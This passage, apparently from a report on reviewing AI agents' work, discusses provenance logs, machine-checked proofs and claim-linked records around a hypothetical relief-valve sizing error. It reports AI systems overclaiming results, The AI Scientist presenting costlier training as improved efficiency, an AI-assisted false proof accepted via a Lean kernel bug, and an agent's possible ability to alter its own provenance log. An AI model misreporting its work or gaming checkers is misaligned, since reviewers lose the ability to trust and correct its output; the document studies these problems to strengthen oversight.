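| Random seeds | A seed is the number that starts a random-number generator, and the same seed gives the same sequence |

Customers of a hosted model control only part of this list, and even careful users miss some of what they control. In July 2026, Brueckner and colleagues compared their own research assistant with two commercial ones, Biomni Lab and Claude Science. Biomni Lab displays no version number, and the researchers didn't record the version of Claude Science or of their own program.

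Once a vendor retires a hosted model, outsiders can no longer query it. If the firm saved the model's full answers, it can still replay the session and rerun the code. It could run the same question through a newer model, but this would be a new attempt at sizing the valve, and a different answer would not show whether the original work was wrong or the models differ. A firm that expects to answer for a valve in ten years could use an open-weight model and keep a copy of it and the software needed to run it.

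### K-Dense BYOK, a recorder outside the agent

Brueckner and colleagues built K-Dense BYOK ("bring your own keys"), a free assistant that runs on the researcher's computer with a model they choose. The agent writes a notebook of its hypotheses, methods, observations and decisions. The application separately records the agent's actions in a provenance log, and the agent has no tool for writing to that log.

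This separation exists because models overstate their results. An earlier benchmark by the same group tested nine models on real scientific requests, and overclaiming was the most common single failure, appearing in 31.4% of assessments. A log that the agent wrote about itself could contain the same exaggerations.

For each action, the application adds a line with the tool, its inputs, the time, the run and the model in use. The line also lists the files the action read or wrote, each with a SHA-256 hash. If someone regenerates a figure after fixing a bug, the application can flag a notebook entry that cites the earlier version.

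The most useful feature for a reviewer is that each link between an action and a file has a label for how the application knows about it:

- **Observed.** The tool named the file, or a comparison of the working folder before and after a command showed that the file had changed.
- **Inferred.** The comparison found a change, but a neighbouring step could have caused it.
- **Declared.** Only the model asserted the link. The application never upgrades this label.

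A reviewer short of time can start with the links not labeled "observed". But that label shows only that a command accessed a file, and the application has no record of what the command did internally.

The application also limits how much it checks and records. It compares at most 20,000 files at a time, doesn't hash files above 512 MB, and keeps at most 200 file links and 4 KB of tool inputs per step. When it reaches one of these limits, it marks the step so that a reviewer knows something is missing. It doesn't mark other gaps. It looks for changes in a file's size or modification time, so it misses a rewrite that preserves both, and it doesn't yet record any work on rented remote computers.

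The largest gap for reproducibility is the software environment. The log omits library versions, the programming language version and random seeds, so it lacks two of the items in the table of things to pin. Brueckner and colleagues say closing this gap comes first among the remaining work.

Their comparison on 20 research prompts shows how easily this information gets lost. K-Dense BYOK delivered a record of the software environment with its results on all 20 prompts, while Claude Science, running the same model, never delivered one. K-Dense BYOK's agent wrote those environment files itself, so they are not part of the observed log. Anthropic's documentation describes an environment record inside Claude Science, but it may not be included in the exported files. Brueckner and colleagues, who designed and scored the comparison, work for the company that makes K-Dense BYOK.

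The log is also not fully independent of the agent. It is a plain-text file in the project folder, and the agent's commands run with the researcher's permissions, so a command could presumably alter the file even though the agent has no tool for that purpose. Regularly sending a hash of the log to an outsider would make such a change detectable.

In the valve session, this recorder would have logged the reading of the old composition sheet at step 37 as an observed link, with the hash of that revision. It might still have missed the step that mattered. If the agent read 44 from the sheet and then typed it into the sizing script, the number passed through the model's own text, which a recorder that monitors files cannot track. The application would also have labelled the old sheet "current" because the file had not changed since the agent read it, whether or not the engineering department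 had issued a newer revision under another name.

### Proofs too long to read

A machine-checked proof can settle whether a claim is true, which hashes and reruns do not, but only if the claim can be stated mathematically. A person or an AI model writes a theorem and its proof as code, and a small program called a kernel checks every step against fixed rules of logic. Lean and Rocq are two widely used systems that work this way.

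Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this makes proofs unusually well suited to language models. If a model writes nonsense, the checker will reject it and the model has to try again. A reviewer needs to trust the checker, which is small, but can ignore how the proof was produced. Replacing a human reader with a checker calls for tool qualification, which means showing that a tool can be trusted enough for its output to need less checking.

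Machine-checked proofs are a serious objection to the idea that people must be able to read a record before they rely on it. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the non-profit organisation that develops Lean ran the code through the checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof a day after the announcement.

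Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, accepts the result without yet understanding it. He calls the computer "way pickier than I am" in Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026), and says a mathematician normally reads a proof to learn why something is true. The checker doesn't explain why, though an engineer who only needs to know whether a valve is large enough can often do without the explanation.

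The same method works on software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a project with Theorem, a formal verification company, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Earlier, verifying a single operating system kernel, seL4, took 20 person-years, according to Anthropic. Claude's proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), so a reviewer reading one line per second without sleeping would need more than five years to read them.

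The project began with existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many generated inputs to see if it crashes. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software") describes how Claude turned these tests into mathematical specifications. Claude then proved that 239 entry points, the places where the tests feed input into the libraries, would not crash under stated conditions, and Rocq checked the proofs. The proofs cover every input up to a set size, while tests can try only some of them. The work uncovered several bugs, including one in an image decoder that appears only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory. Claude also repaired bugs and wrote new proofs for the repaired software.

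The guarantees hold only for the stated properties, inputs and assumptions. They cover single-threaded programs running on RISC-V processors in a simplified model of the Linux operating system. They concern crashes and memory errors, so a library that decoded images incorrectly could still pass.

A person still has to read the theorem, even if nobody reads the proof. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is short: for any whole number n above 2, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes a Lean proof of 13 million lines. About 7% of those lines, excluding boilerplate, came from failed early attempts, which doesn't affect whether the proof is valid. But if Claude had stated and proved the theorem only for values of n that are multiples of 4, Lean would still have accepted the proof, and a reader who looked only at the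 checker's result would have believed that the whole theorem was settled.

The reader also has to look at the proof's assumptions. An author can add an axiom, which the checker accepts without proof, or fill in for an unfinished step with a placeholder that Lean calls "sorry". Lean can list both, so looking for them takes little time. Anthropic's team also compared its theorem with the version already in Lean's standard library of mathematics, which guards against proving a subtly different statement.

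Reading the statement is harder outside pure mathematics. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, by the cryptographic software developer Succinct, reports that a reader may need to check only a few lines for a mathematical theorem, but a full cryptographic protocol can require a thousand lines of Lean. Succinct had Claude put the English statements and the Lean code side by side, and found that this made the review much easier. Even without this, checking the statements took much less effort than verifying every argument by hand.

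The checker can also be wrong. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about a simple rule for generating sequences of numbers. The proof was invalid, but Lean accepted it because it exploited a bug in the kernel. According to the release notes of Lean (2026), the bug allowed a malicious program to get any theorem accepted. The developers issued a fix one hour after receiving a report on July 28, according to their account quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came almost four months later.

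Running a proof through several independently written kernels offers some protection, since they are unlikely to contain the same bug. Another checker, nanoda, did not have the bug found in Lean's kernel. But Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit that bug and a different one in nanoda at once. Cross-checking therefore protects well against accidents but less well against someone trying to get a false proof accepted. This matters for AI agents, which may try thousands of variations until a checker accepts one.

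Errors can also lie outside the proof. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes fuzzed a verified file-compression program and found a memory error. The fault was in the Lean runtime, the supporting software the program needs to run. The proof rested on the assumption that this software was correct.

### The valve passes every check

Suppose the firm applies all of this to the relief valve. The hash chain is intact, and its last hash has an outside timestamp from the day of the approval. The sizing script returns 780 mm² on every run. Lean accepts Claude's proof that an opening of 780 mm² is large enough if the gas has a molecular weight of 44 and the pressure, temperature and mass flow are as given. The valve is still about 4% too small, even though all these results are correct.

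One advantage of the theorem over the log is that the molecular weight has to appear among its assumptions, in a statement an engineer can read in a minute. In the log, it is one number among 2 million tokens. An engineer who remembered that the current value is 36 would see the error immediately. Anyone else would have to look up the value in the composition sheet, and Lean would accept the proof either way.

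## Readability: the cost of answering a question from the record

Readability is the chance that a given reviewer answers a given question correctly from the record in the time available:

R(L, q, r, t) = P(reviewer r answers question q correctly from record L within time t)

The same record can be readable for one question and unreadable for another. In 11 minutes, the valve engineer could almost certainly have found the area the agent calculated, because the memo gives it. The engineer was much less likely to find which revision of the composition sheet supplied the molecular weight, because that meant picking out step 37 from 400. A colleague who already knew about the newer revision would have had a better chance with the same log in the same time.

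A fair test of readability needs questions whose answers are hard to guess. Someone who tosses a coin will be right half the time about whether a valve is large enough, and an engineer who approves every memo will be right whenever the work is sound. Asking where an error entered is more informative.

*LongRCA Bench* (2026), a collection of failed agent runs, shows that people answer some questions from a record less reliably than others. Twenty-two master's and doctoral students in computer science read complete histories of the runs, with AI-written summaries to help them navigate. For each run, they named the role in the system that was responsible for the failure and the step at which it began. When two students read the same run, they agreed on the role in 66.1% of cases but on the exact step in only 40.3%, and 38.1% of pairs were more than 20 steps apart. Part of the difference between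 the two agreement rates is due to chance, because there are fewer roles than steps to choose from. But if each failure has a single true starting step, at least one student in every disagreeing pair was wrong about it, which means at least about 30% of the answers about the step were wrong.

Agreement between annotators has varied in other projects. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three people checked every step of long agent runs for errors and reached only moderate agreement (a κ of 0.538). The two annotators per run in *Failure as a Process* (2026) agreed more closely, with scores between 0.78 and 0.94, but they started from a draft by Claude Opus 4.6. The draft may have made the runs easier to understand, or both annotators may have repeated its mistakes.

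### Reading 2 million tokens

A token is about three quarters of an English word, so the valve log has about 1.5 million words. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. At a rounded 240,

1,500,000 ÷ 240 = 6,250 minutes ≈ 104 hours,

or 13 working days of eight hours. In 11 minutes, the engineer could have read 2,640 words, which is about 3,500 tokens. The session averages 5,000 tokens per step, so that isn't enough time to read one average step.

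Reviewers don't read logs at the same speed as ordinary prose, because they can skip boilerplate but have to slow down for code and tables. *TRAIL* (2025), a set of agent runs with labelled errors, gives measured times. Annotators who read the recorded operations in order averaged 30 minutes for a run that answered a research question and 40 minutes for one that repaired software. Rounds of checking brought the totals to about 110 and 120 minutes. The runs in one round of checking averaged about 21 and 15 operations. If those lengths are typical, a single pass through 400 steps at the same pace would take roughly 10 to 18 hours, still at least 50 times as long as the engineer spent.

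The valve session is long by current standards. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) covers 635,886 sessions of coding agents from public software projects, with an average of 45.6 tool calls per session. But shorter sessions also take hours to read. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) logged 2.5 billion tokens from 21,730 agent runs across nine benchmarks, which comes to about 115,000 tokens per run, or six hours of reading. Some of this may be repeated text, because agents usually send the model the session's history again at each step. *SearchAuditor* (2026) reports that failed runs of search agents average 65,100 tokens, and describes reading each one from end to end without guidance as "prohibitively slow".

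People often accept an agent's work much faster than this. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* covers 230 changes that agents proposed and software projects accepted in May and early June 2026. Of these, 44.3% had no human review. For OpenAI's Codex, the median time to acceptance was 11 minutes, including any waiting time.

### Why the answer is hard to find

A long record can still be readable if its order suits the reader's question. A telephone directory lets anyone quickly find a number from a name, but finding a name from a number is very slow because the entries are in alphabetical order. Logs are in time order, which is similarly unhelpful to a reader who wants to know where a figure came from. *Managing Opacity* (Stohl, Stohl and Leonardi, 2016) describes a similar problem at the London School of Economics library, which had three separate catalogues in the early 1970s. One listed books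 in the order they had arrived, so readers had to go through the titles one by one to find a book in that part of the library.

Time order also scatters the evidence for a single claim. Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTrails*, point out that chronological logs obscure how an agent's actions depend on the files it uses and creates. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, found the same difficulty when they planted errors in agents' research reports and had AI auditors look for them. From one report, they removed a warning that the agent had used the same data to choose its model and to evaluate it. The evidence was still in the agent's files but spread over separate experiments, and all three auditors missed the change.

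A record may also have too much detail or too little. An operating system's audit log has an entry each time a program reads a file or opens a network connection. *ProPatrol* (Milajerdi, 2018) puts the usual volume at 5,000 to 500,000 entries a minute, of which only a tiny part concerns any attack. An investigator who wants to know which email the victim opened has to piece the answer together from many entries. Other records have too little detail. In the test by Queen and colleagues, one dataset summary left out the actual coverage and only pointed to another file that had it. Three of six auditors failed to notice that the report had raised the coverage figure from 44.3% to 58.7%.

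Most steps in a session are routine. According to Richards and colleagues, file operations make up 39.9% of coding agents' tool calls, shell commands 37.4%, and setup and progress updates 14.2%. Hiding such steps to show reviewers only the decisions can hide some decisions too, because agents often make decisions by doing something routine. Step 37 was an ordinary file read, so a filter that removed file reads would have hidden the error.

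Reviewers also need to know the vocabulary. Stohl and colleagues note that jargon is clear only to the group that uses it. An engineer may understand relieving pressures but not tool results, and a software auditor the reverse. Agents' files add more labels. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) traced a value of 0.1000 in one agent's paper to a setting labelled "train_profiles g3 base", which means little to anyone who hasn't read the code. A common log format only partly solves this. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), who reviewed 90 studies in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, warn that records with the same structure may not have the same meaning.

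Finally, a record can contain several candidates for one figure. The value 0.1000 appeared 24 times in that agent's files. The paper presented it as a particular model's result, but human annotators judged that the files did not support that claim. The valve log gives two values for one quantity, 44 and 36, and a reviewer who finds only one has no reason to look for the other.

### The growth of possible dependencies

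A reviewer who finds a suspicious entry has to work out what led to it and what it affected. Investigators of computer attacks faced this problem long before AI agents existed. They turn a log into a graph that links each program to the files and network connections it used, then trace the damage back to its source. The log shows what a program read and wrote, but usually not which input went into which output. To be safe, investigators assume that every output may depend on every earlier input. A program that reads 200 files and then writes 50 has 200 × 50 = 10,000 possible links, even if each output came from only one or two files. Researchers call this dependency explosion, and *HADES* (2024), a paper on a system for detecting network attacks, attributes it to long-running programs.

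In *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition*, Lee, Zhang and Xu give an example in which a user visits 11 websites and receives 14 emails in 29 minutes. One email has a malicious link. The user clicks it, and the browser downloads a program that gives an attacker access to the computer. An administrator later finds the program running and wants to know where it came from. The log links the browser to 225 network connections, any of which could be the source, and the whole graph has 354 edges.

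Timestamps are not enough to identify the connection a download came from, because the browser handles several pages at once and delays writing files. The connection closest in time to the download was a harmless one to Google.

Lee and colleagues' solution is to divide a program's activity into units. A long-running program usually works in a loop, handling one event, such as a click or an incoming message, on each pass. All 94 programs they studied had this structure. Their tool, BEEP, treats each pass as a unit and records where it begins and ends and when it hands data to another. BEEP then links each output only to the inputs to its own unit and to any units that passed data to it. This reduced the graph from 354 edges to 23, and the graph still led back to the right email. Across three case studies, the graphs became about 41 times smaller on average. An older method, which divides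 a program's activity at each network read, left 145 edges but lost the connection to the email.

Other methods try to guess which links matter. *After the Breach* (2024), an overview of how companies respond to attacks, describes one tool that separates normal from anomalous behaviour and another that samples representative paths through the graph. *Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs* (2020) objects that such methods expect an attack to involve unusual links, so an attacker can defeat them by staying quiet for a long time or adding intermediate steps. It recommends recording finer detail in the first place. Whatever the method, the graph has to shrink enormously. *A Benign Activity Extraction Method for Malignant Activity Identification using Data Provenance* (2025) cites a survey in which technical managers wanted about 10 to 100 edges, whereas real graphs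 can have more than a million.

In an agent session, the number of possible links grows with the square of the number of steps. In the standard design, as *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (2025) sets out, the model receives the whole history of the session each time it chooses an action. Step 2 may depend on step 1, step 3 on steps 1 and 2, and so on. For *n* steps, the number of possible links is n(n − 1)/2, which for the valve session is

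400 × 399 ÷ 2 = 79,800.

Checking about 80,000 links at ten seconds each would take about 222 hours. Most of the possible links in a browser's graph are false, because the browser mostly keeps its pages apart. An agent's model, however, did receive the earlier steps, and the log doesn't show which of them influenced it.

Dividing the work into units would help here too. If the firm had split the valve job into 20 sessions of 20 steps, each starting without the others' history, there would be 20 × 190 = 3,800 possible links, plus any links created by passing information between sessions. The sizing session could have started from a short list of inputs that included the molecular weight. Looking for unusual links would have been less useful, because reading a composition sheet is a normal part of sizing a valve. A reviewer who starts from one claim needs only the links behind that claim, so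 a record that connects claims to their sources avoids most of the work.

### What a search can find

Software can search 2 million tokens in seconds, so some questions can be answered without anyone reading the log. An engineer who suspected the molecular weight could search for that phrase and quickly find both revisions of the composition sheet. A search tool makes the log much more readable for that engineer and that question.

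But the engineer would have to suspect the molecular weight first. Stohl and colleagues call knowing what information exists and who has it "directory knowledge", and observe that people without it often don't know what they don't know. A search for "molecular weight" would also miss the old sheet if it says "MW" or "mol. wt.", and a search for 44 would also return timestamps, line numbers and unrelated figures.

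Searching for the memo's numbers would only have reassured the engineer, because 780 appears in the output of the sizing script and 44 appears in a composition sheet. To measure how misleading this kind of check can be, Alfaqeeh and colleagues hand-labelled 256 numerical claims in papers that nine AI agents had written about their own experiments on fifteen research problems. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. A check that looked only for the number somewhere in the files accepted between 87% and 95% of these misattributed numbers. Even a stricter check, that 780 came from the calculation the memo describes, would pass in the valve case, because the error is in one of the calculation's inputs.

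A checklist that requires the engineer to look up the source and current value of every input avoids part of this problem, but only for the kinds of error people have learned to expect. A reviewer can ask an AI assistant to read the whole log and answer a vaguer question, such as whether any input is out of date, but then has to decide whether to believe the answer.

### Accidental and deliberate opacity

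The valve log was unintentionally hard to read, an example of what Stohl and colleagues call inadvertent opacity, in which an organisation releases so much information that the important parts get lost. In strategic opacity, an organisation deliberately hides something it has to disclose among so much other information that readers are unlikely to find it.

Both can occur when information is highly visible, which Stohl and colleagues define as recorded and stored, approved for release, and accessible to outsiders. They argue that beyond some point more visibility makes an organisation less transparent, which they call the transparency paradox. Their argument is theoretical, and they do not measure where that point lies. It also depends partly on how they define access, which includes the effort of obtaining information, even mental effort. One could therefore reply that a record too large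 to use was never very accessible. On either account, releasing more material can leave a reviewer worse off.

The file alone may not show whether the firm was careless or wanted to bury the composition sheet, because it could send an investigator the same 2 million tokens in either case. The investigator would have to look at the firm's conduct, such as whether its staff had an index that it left out of the disclosure, or how it responds to a direct question about the molecular weight. A better format may be enough to fix carelessness, but a firm with something to hide can find ways around any format it controls.

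Stohl and colleagues also describe how an organisation can brief selected audiences before a full announcement. When the complete information arrives, these people think they already know it and examine it less closely. A memo can have a similar effect without anyone intending it. The valve engineer had the agent's figure of a 6% margin before having any reason to open the log.

### Reviewability as a standard

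Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, propose a standard that accounts for these problems. A decision process is reviewable if the organisation keeps the technical and organisational records people need to assess it, in a form suited to those people. Recording everything does not meet this standard, and Cobbe and colleagues warn that it can inadvertently create opacity.

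Cobbe and colleagues take the approach from English administrative law, in which courts reviewing a public body's decision generally ask whether the process was correct, not whether the outcome was right. Decision-makers must consider all the relevant information and may not rely on inaccurate information. Cobbe and colleagues do not want to impose these legal duties on private firms, but the same reasoning applies to the valve. The process went wrong when the agent relied on an outdated composition sheet, and a reviewer can establish this without knowing how the model works internally.

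At each stage, from commissioning to investigation, the organisation asks who may have to account for what was done, and to whom, and chooses its records accordingly. A regulator may need different information from a court or an internal auditor. Records of a system's use should include what the system showed its users and what people actually did, since practice often differs from the written procedure.

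The raw valve log only partly satisfies Cobbe and colleagues' four criteria:

| Criterion | Meaning | The raw valve log |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | It suits those who owe the account and those who receive it | The relevant entries are there, among hundreds of others |
| Accurate | It is correct, complete and representative | Yes for the agent's actions, no for the engineer's review |
| Proportionate | Its level of detail matches what the recipient needs to understand | No, with 2 million tokens for three claims |
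| Comprehensible | The likely recipients can understand it | Not in 11 minutes |

These criteria can conflict, because a record has to be complete to be accurate but has to leave things out to be proportionate. The organisation also has to predict who will ask about its decisions and what they will want to know. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge that raw records may need converting into a more usable form and leave the methods to further research. They also give no measure of whether a record is comprehensible.

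A firm can test whether a record meets the definition of readability by giving it to people like its intended reviewers, setting a time limit and asking a question to which the firm already knows the answer. For the valve, it could include an outdated composition sheet in a practice session and count how many engineers find it within 11 minutes.

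## Linking each claim to its evidence

The engineer who received the valve memo had to accept or reject three claims. The log starts with the agent's first action, and most of its 400 steps have no bearing on those claims. A record can instead start with the claims and link each one to the calculations, files and checks behind it, so that a reviewer opens only that evidence.

The saving depends on how much of a session counts as evidence. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) measured this for 96 runs of web-browsing agents. Two researchers marked every step that a person would need to trace or verify the final answer. On average, they marked 3.1 of 12.3 steps, or about a quarter. The others were mostly page loads, failed attempts and abandoned searches.

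### How LEDGER builds its graph

In *LEDGER*, Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) describe a program that builds a claim-based record as a layered graph while an agent works. The program runs beside the agent, which needs no changes. They tried it with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent.

The bottom layer consists of trace records, which preserve what happened in the session. Codex sends a notification at fixed moments, such as when the user submits a prompt or a tool finishes. LEDGER saves these notifications and copies the session's transcript unchanged. A parser with fixed rules then sorts the transcript into messages, tool calls, results and a few other kinds of record, each linked to its place in the original. It also notes any row it doesn't recognise, so the row isn't silently lost.

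An AI model, which Kim and colleagues call the tracer agent, reads the trace records and builds the layers above them. It groups closely related records into evidence nodes, so a tool call and its result become one node. Files, tables, plots and other objects that a reviewer can open after the session get their own evidence nodes, called artifact nodes. The tracer finds these objects by reading the commands and their output. It then groups evidence nodes into workflow nodes, each representing a phase of the job: context, planning, inspection, execution, validation or a claim.

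The tracer also draws edges, or links, between the nodes. An edge has one of six types:

| Edge | Meaning | In the valve session |
|---|---|---|
| frames | A requirement or plan sets the context for later work | The engineer's instruction frames the sizing |
| uses | A piece of work takes a file or other resource as input | Step 37 uses the old composition sheet |
| produces | A piece of work creates or changes something | The sizing script produces the figure of 780 mm² |
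| informs | A result shapes a later analysis or action | The molecular weight of 44 informs the sizing |
| checked_by | A later step tests a change or result | No step tests whether the sheet is current |
| supports | Evidence justifies a claim or choice | The script's output supports the first claim |

In the first of two case studies, Codex cleaned a set of hourly air-quality readings and described how pollution varies over a typical day. Its first script crashed because an optional software component was missing. The graph linked the crash to the repairs, the successful rerun and the checks on the output. A reviewer could trace the reported daily pattern back through the plot and tables to the commands that made them.

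The second job was to add a function to NetworkX, a Python library for working with graphs, that finds a shortest path visiting given points in order. Codex's first version passed its tests. The agent only afterwards checked how the library's existing functions handle missing points, then added a safeguard and a test for it. The finished code contains one function, and the agent reports one passing test run in its final message. The provenance graph records the two stages separately, so a reviewer can tell which test covered which behaviour.

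Kim and colleagues inspected both sessions themselves and did not test whether other people could review the work faster or more accurately with the graph. They did not measure how many of the tracer's edges were correct. Neither case study includes a false final claim, which is what a reviewer most needs to catch. The two cases show that the program can build a path from a claim to its evidence that looks usable, but not that people can find errors with it.

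Kim and colleagues stress that the layers deserve different amounts of trust. The trace records come from fixed rules and preserve the order and source of what the program captured. Everything above them is an AI model's interpretation, including which records belong together and which evidence supports which claim. These choices can be "incomplete, unstable, or wrong", so Kim and colleagues call the graph an aid to auditing and keep the trace records one click away. Reviewers can also inspect the tracer's own logs. However, a reviewer who checks all of this for every edge still has to read the log.

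### What ran and why the claim is right

A provenance record can accurately link a claim to sources that do not support it. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, give an example from The AI Scientist, an automated research system made by Sakana AI. Its task was to make neural network training more energy-efficient. Its experiment gave higher accuracy but used 23% more computation and took 18% longer. The system reported this as improved efficiency. A provenance record could correctly trace that claim to the experiment, even though the experiment contradicts it.

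Rasheed and colleagues conclude that workflow provenance, including records in the W3C PROV format, shows what a system ran but not why a claim is right. They propose a graph that links sources, reasoning steps and claims with edges labelled "supports", "contradicts", "refines" or "prerequisite". Each "supports" edge has a strength between 0 and 1 that measures how far the source entails the claim.

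Some practitioners reply that timestamped logs are enough, and cheaper to keep. Rasheed and colleagues answer that the logs of The AI Scientist showed what had run, but independent evaluators still needed hours to work out where the reasoning went wrong. This is a good argument that logs take too long to review, but a weaker one that they lack the necessary information, because the evaluators did find the error, as a patient reader of the valve log would. Adding reasoning steps to the graph also brings back the problem from Young's hint tests, that a model's written reasoning may omit what drove its answer.

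*Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du and colleagues, 2026) separates support from derivation in a similar way. A sentence in a final report may derive from an earlier draft but have no support in the data it mentions. The paper proposes giving each claim its own entry in the record that points to the evidence and, where possible, to the exact field and value the agent used. In its example, an agent writes that a new method improves accuracy by 4.2 percentage points, while the experiment's log shows a smaller gain or none. The claim's entry points to the relevant row of results, a checking program compares the two numbers, and the record lists the claim as "unsupported". A reviewer can then search for all unsupported claims, or claims without evidence, and skip the thousands of other events. If someone later disproves a claim, the record keeps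 the old entry and adds the new verdict.

To measure whether such a record is any good, Rasheed and colleagues define four quantities. The valve memo would do well on three of them:

| Measure | Definition | The valve memo |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | Share of claims with a complete path to their sources | 3 of 3, if the paths are complete |
| Provenance soundness | Share of claim–source pairs in which the source supports the claim strongly enough | High, because the old sheet does give 44 and the script does return 780 |
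| Contradiction transparency | Share of the conflicts between sources that the system reports | 0 of 1, because nobody reported that one sheet has 44 and the other 36 |
| Audit effort | Average time an expert needs to verify a claim | Low |

Only contradiction transparency exposes the problem, but it can't be calculated until someone has found the conflict. Checking every pair of the 60 files would take 60 × 59 ÷ 2 = 1,770 comparisons. Software could do that, but it would need rules for which differences matter.

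Rasheed and colleagues also suggest estimating audit effort automatically, by counting the steps and sources on a claim's path. Omitting a step or source therefore improves the score. For example, without a check that the sheet was current, the path behind 780 mm² is shorter, so the memo would score better. Their position paper illustrates its measures on one small example and reports no audit times from real reviewers.

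### What a summary gives up

Claim-based records have a predecessor in research on shrinking provenance graphs. *Utilizing Provenance in Reusable Research Objects* illustrates the need with a workflow from 2018. People would draw it with 12 nodes and 13 edges, but its automatic record has 146 nodes and 321 edges.

Lee, Ludäscher and Glavic (2020), in *Approximate Summaries for Why and Why-not Provenance (Extended Version)*, say that a summary should be concise, complete and informative, but usually can't be the best possible in all three respects. The full provenance graph is complete and informative but too long, while a single pattern of only blanks ("some listing was unavailable at some price") is concise and complete but uninformative. Their example is an analyst at Airbnb who has to explain why a Seattle neighbourhood had no shared rooms on a certain date. Even a sample of six listings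 allows 2,160 combinations of values that could have produced such a room and didn't, and the full data allow about 15 trillion. One of these, that listing 8403 was not available for $130, is true but useless to the analyst's manager. A better summary is that no shared room in any apartment was available at any price. This covers about 12.8% of the combinations in the full data, and the method prints that percentage beside the pattern so a reader can see how much is left unexplained.

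Other methods save space by merging nodes, but they lose precision. *Aggregation by Provenance Types* (Moreau, 2015) groups things that have the same kind of history, up to a chosen number of links back. In five of six test graphs, this cut the number of most kinds of node by a factor of 3 to 10. The counts on the merged links also helped to reveal unusual events. But in a graph from a project to map evacuation routes, the method grouped voting on a building with drawing a route, because both activities used a building and had a user and a plan. Unless someone had labelled them differently beforehand, it would probably also merge the valve's two composition sheets, because both are files that the agent read and neither has a recorded history. The summary would then show one node for both documents and omit the conflict between 44 and 36.

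Grouping steps has a related effect, because it can introduce false dependencies. Alper, Belhajjame and Goble (2016), in *Automatic vs Manual Provenance Abstractions*, call a summary sound if it contains no false dependencies, and complete if it keeps all the real ones among the data that remain. If someone collapses the whole valve session into one box called "prepare memo", with 60 files going in and a memo coming out, both composition sheets appear to be sources for all three claims. That summary is complete but unsound. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2009) warn in *Detecting and resolving unsound workflow views for correct provenance analysis* that unsound views lead to incorrect conclusions about where results came from.

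Alper and colleagues also compared four automatic summaries of a text-analysis workflow with one its designer had made by hand. The summaries largely matched the designer's choice of important activities, but not the choice of data. In three of the four, none of the data points they kept were ones the designer had chosen to show, and in the fourth, half were. The programs kept the data next to each important activity, whereas the designer had shown results from a few steps later, after other steps had removed the technical packaging. This is a single workflow, but it shows a risk for claim-based records, because a summary can describe the process correctly and still omit the number a reviewer wants.

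A shorter record may also lose evidence. Michael, Mink and colleagues (2020), in *On the Forensic Validity of Approximated Audit Logs*, tested methods for shrinking the logs that organisations use to investigate break-ins. Across six attack scenarios, the methods cut logs by up to 93.7% but kept as little as 7.3% of the evidence about the attacker. One method deletes events about things that no longer exist, so it can delete the record of the network connection an attacker used to copy out data. A more cautious method deletes only events that could not have carried new information, such as a program's second write to a file when it has read nothing since the first. It kept every event in which information flowed but saved less space.

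Michael and colleagues' own method removes file activity that fits a program's usual pattern, and it kept all the events that identified the attacks. But in the valve session it might well remove step 37, because reading a composition sheet is ordinary file activity for an agent that sizes valves. Any guarantee that a method keeps everything relevant depends on how relevance is defined, and a definition made for break-ins does not cover outdated data sheets.

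### The valve record, starting from its claims

The firm could rebuild the valve record around the memo's three claims and keep the full log underneath. The path behind the first claim would look like this:

| Node | What the reviewer sees | Edge to the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Claim 1 | The required area is 780 mm² | |
| Script output | 780 mm² | supports |
| Sizing calculation | The inputs, including a molecular weight of 44 | produces |
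| Step 37 | The agent reads the molecular weight from a composition sheet | informs |
| Composition sheet | The revision number and the value 44 | uses |
| Check that the sheet was current | Nothing | checked_by (missing) |

The reviewer opens five nodes and finds the sixth empty. To fill it, the reviewer looks up the current revision, sees the value 36 and recalculates the area as 862 mm², which is more than the chosen valve's 830 mm². The reviewer can see from the edge between the first claim and the second that the second fails as well. If the pressure-loss calculation behind the third claim also used the molecular weight, the same composition sheet would appear on its path, and the reviewer would know to redo that calculation too.

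The path above follows only one input. The pressure, temperature and mass flow would each add a step and a source file, bringing the first claim to 11 nodes. The second claim adds about three, for the claim itself, the valve's data sheet and the step that read it. If the third claim needs as many as the first, all three rest on about 25 nodes, compared with 400 steps in the log.

The edges should lead to exact values, as Yin and colleagues propose. Reading one average step in full would take longer than the engineer's 11 minutes, but with a link to the line containing the 44, the engineer can check step 37 in seconds.

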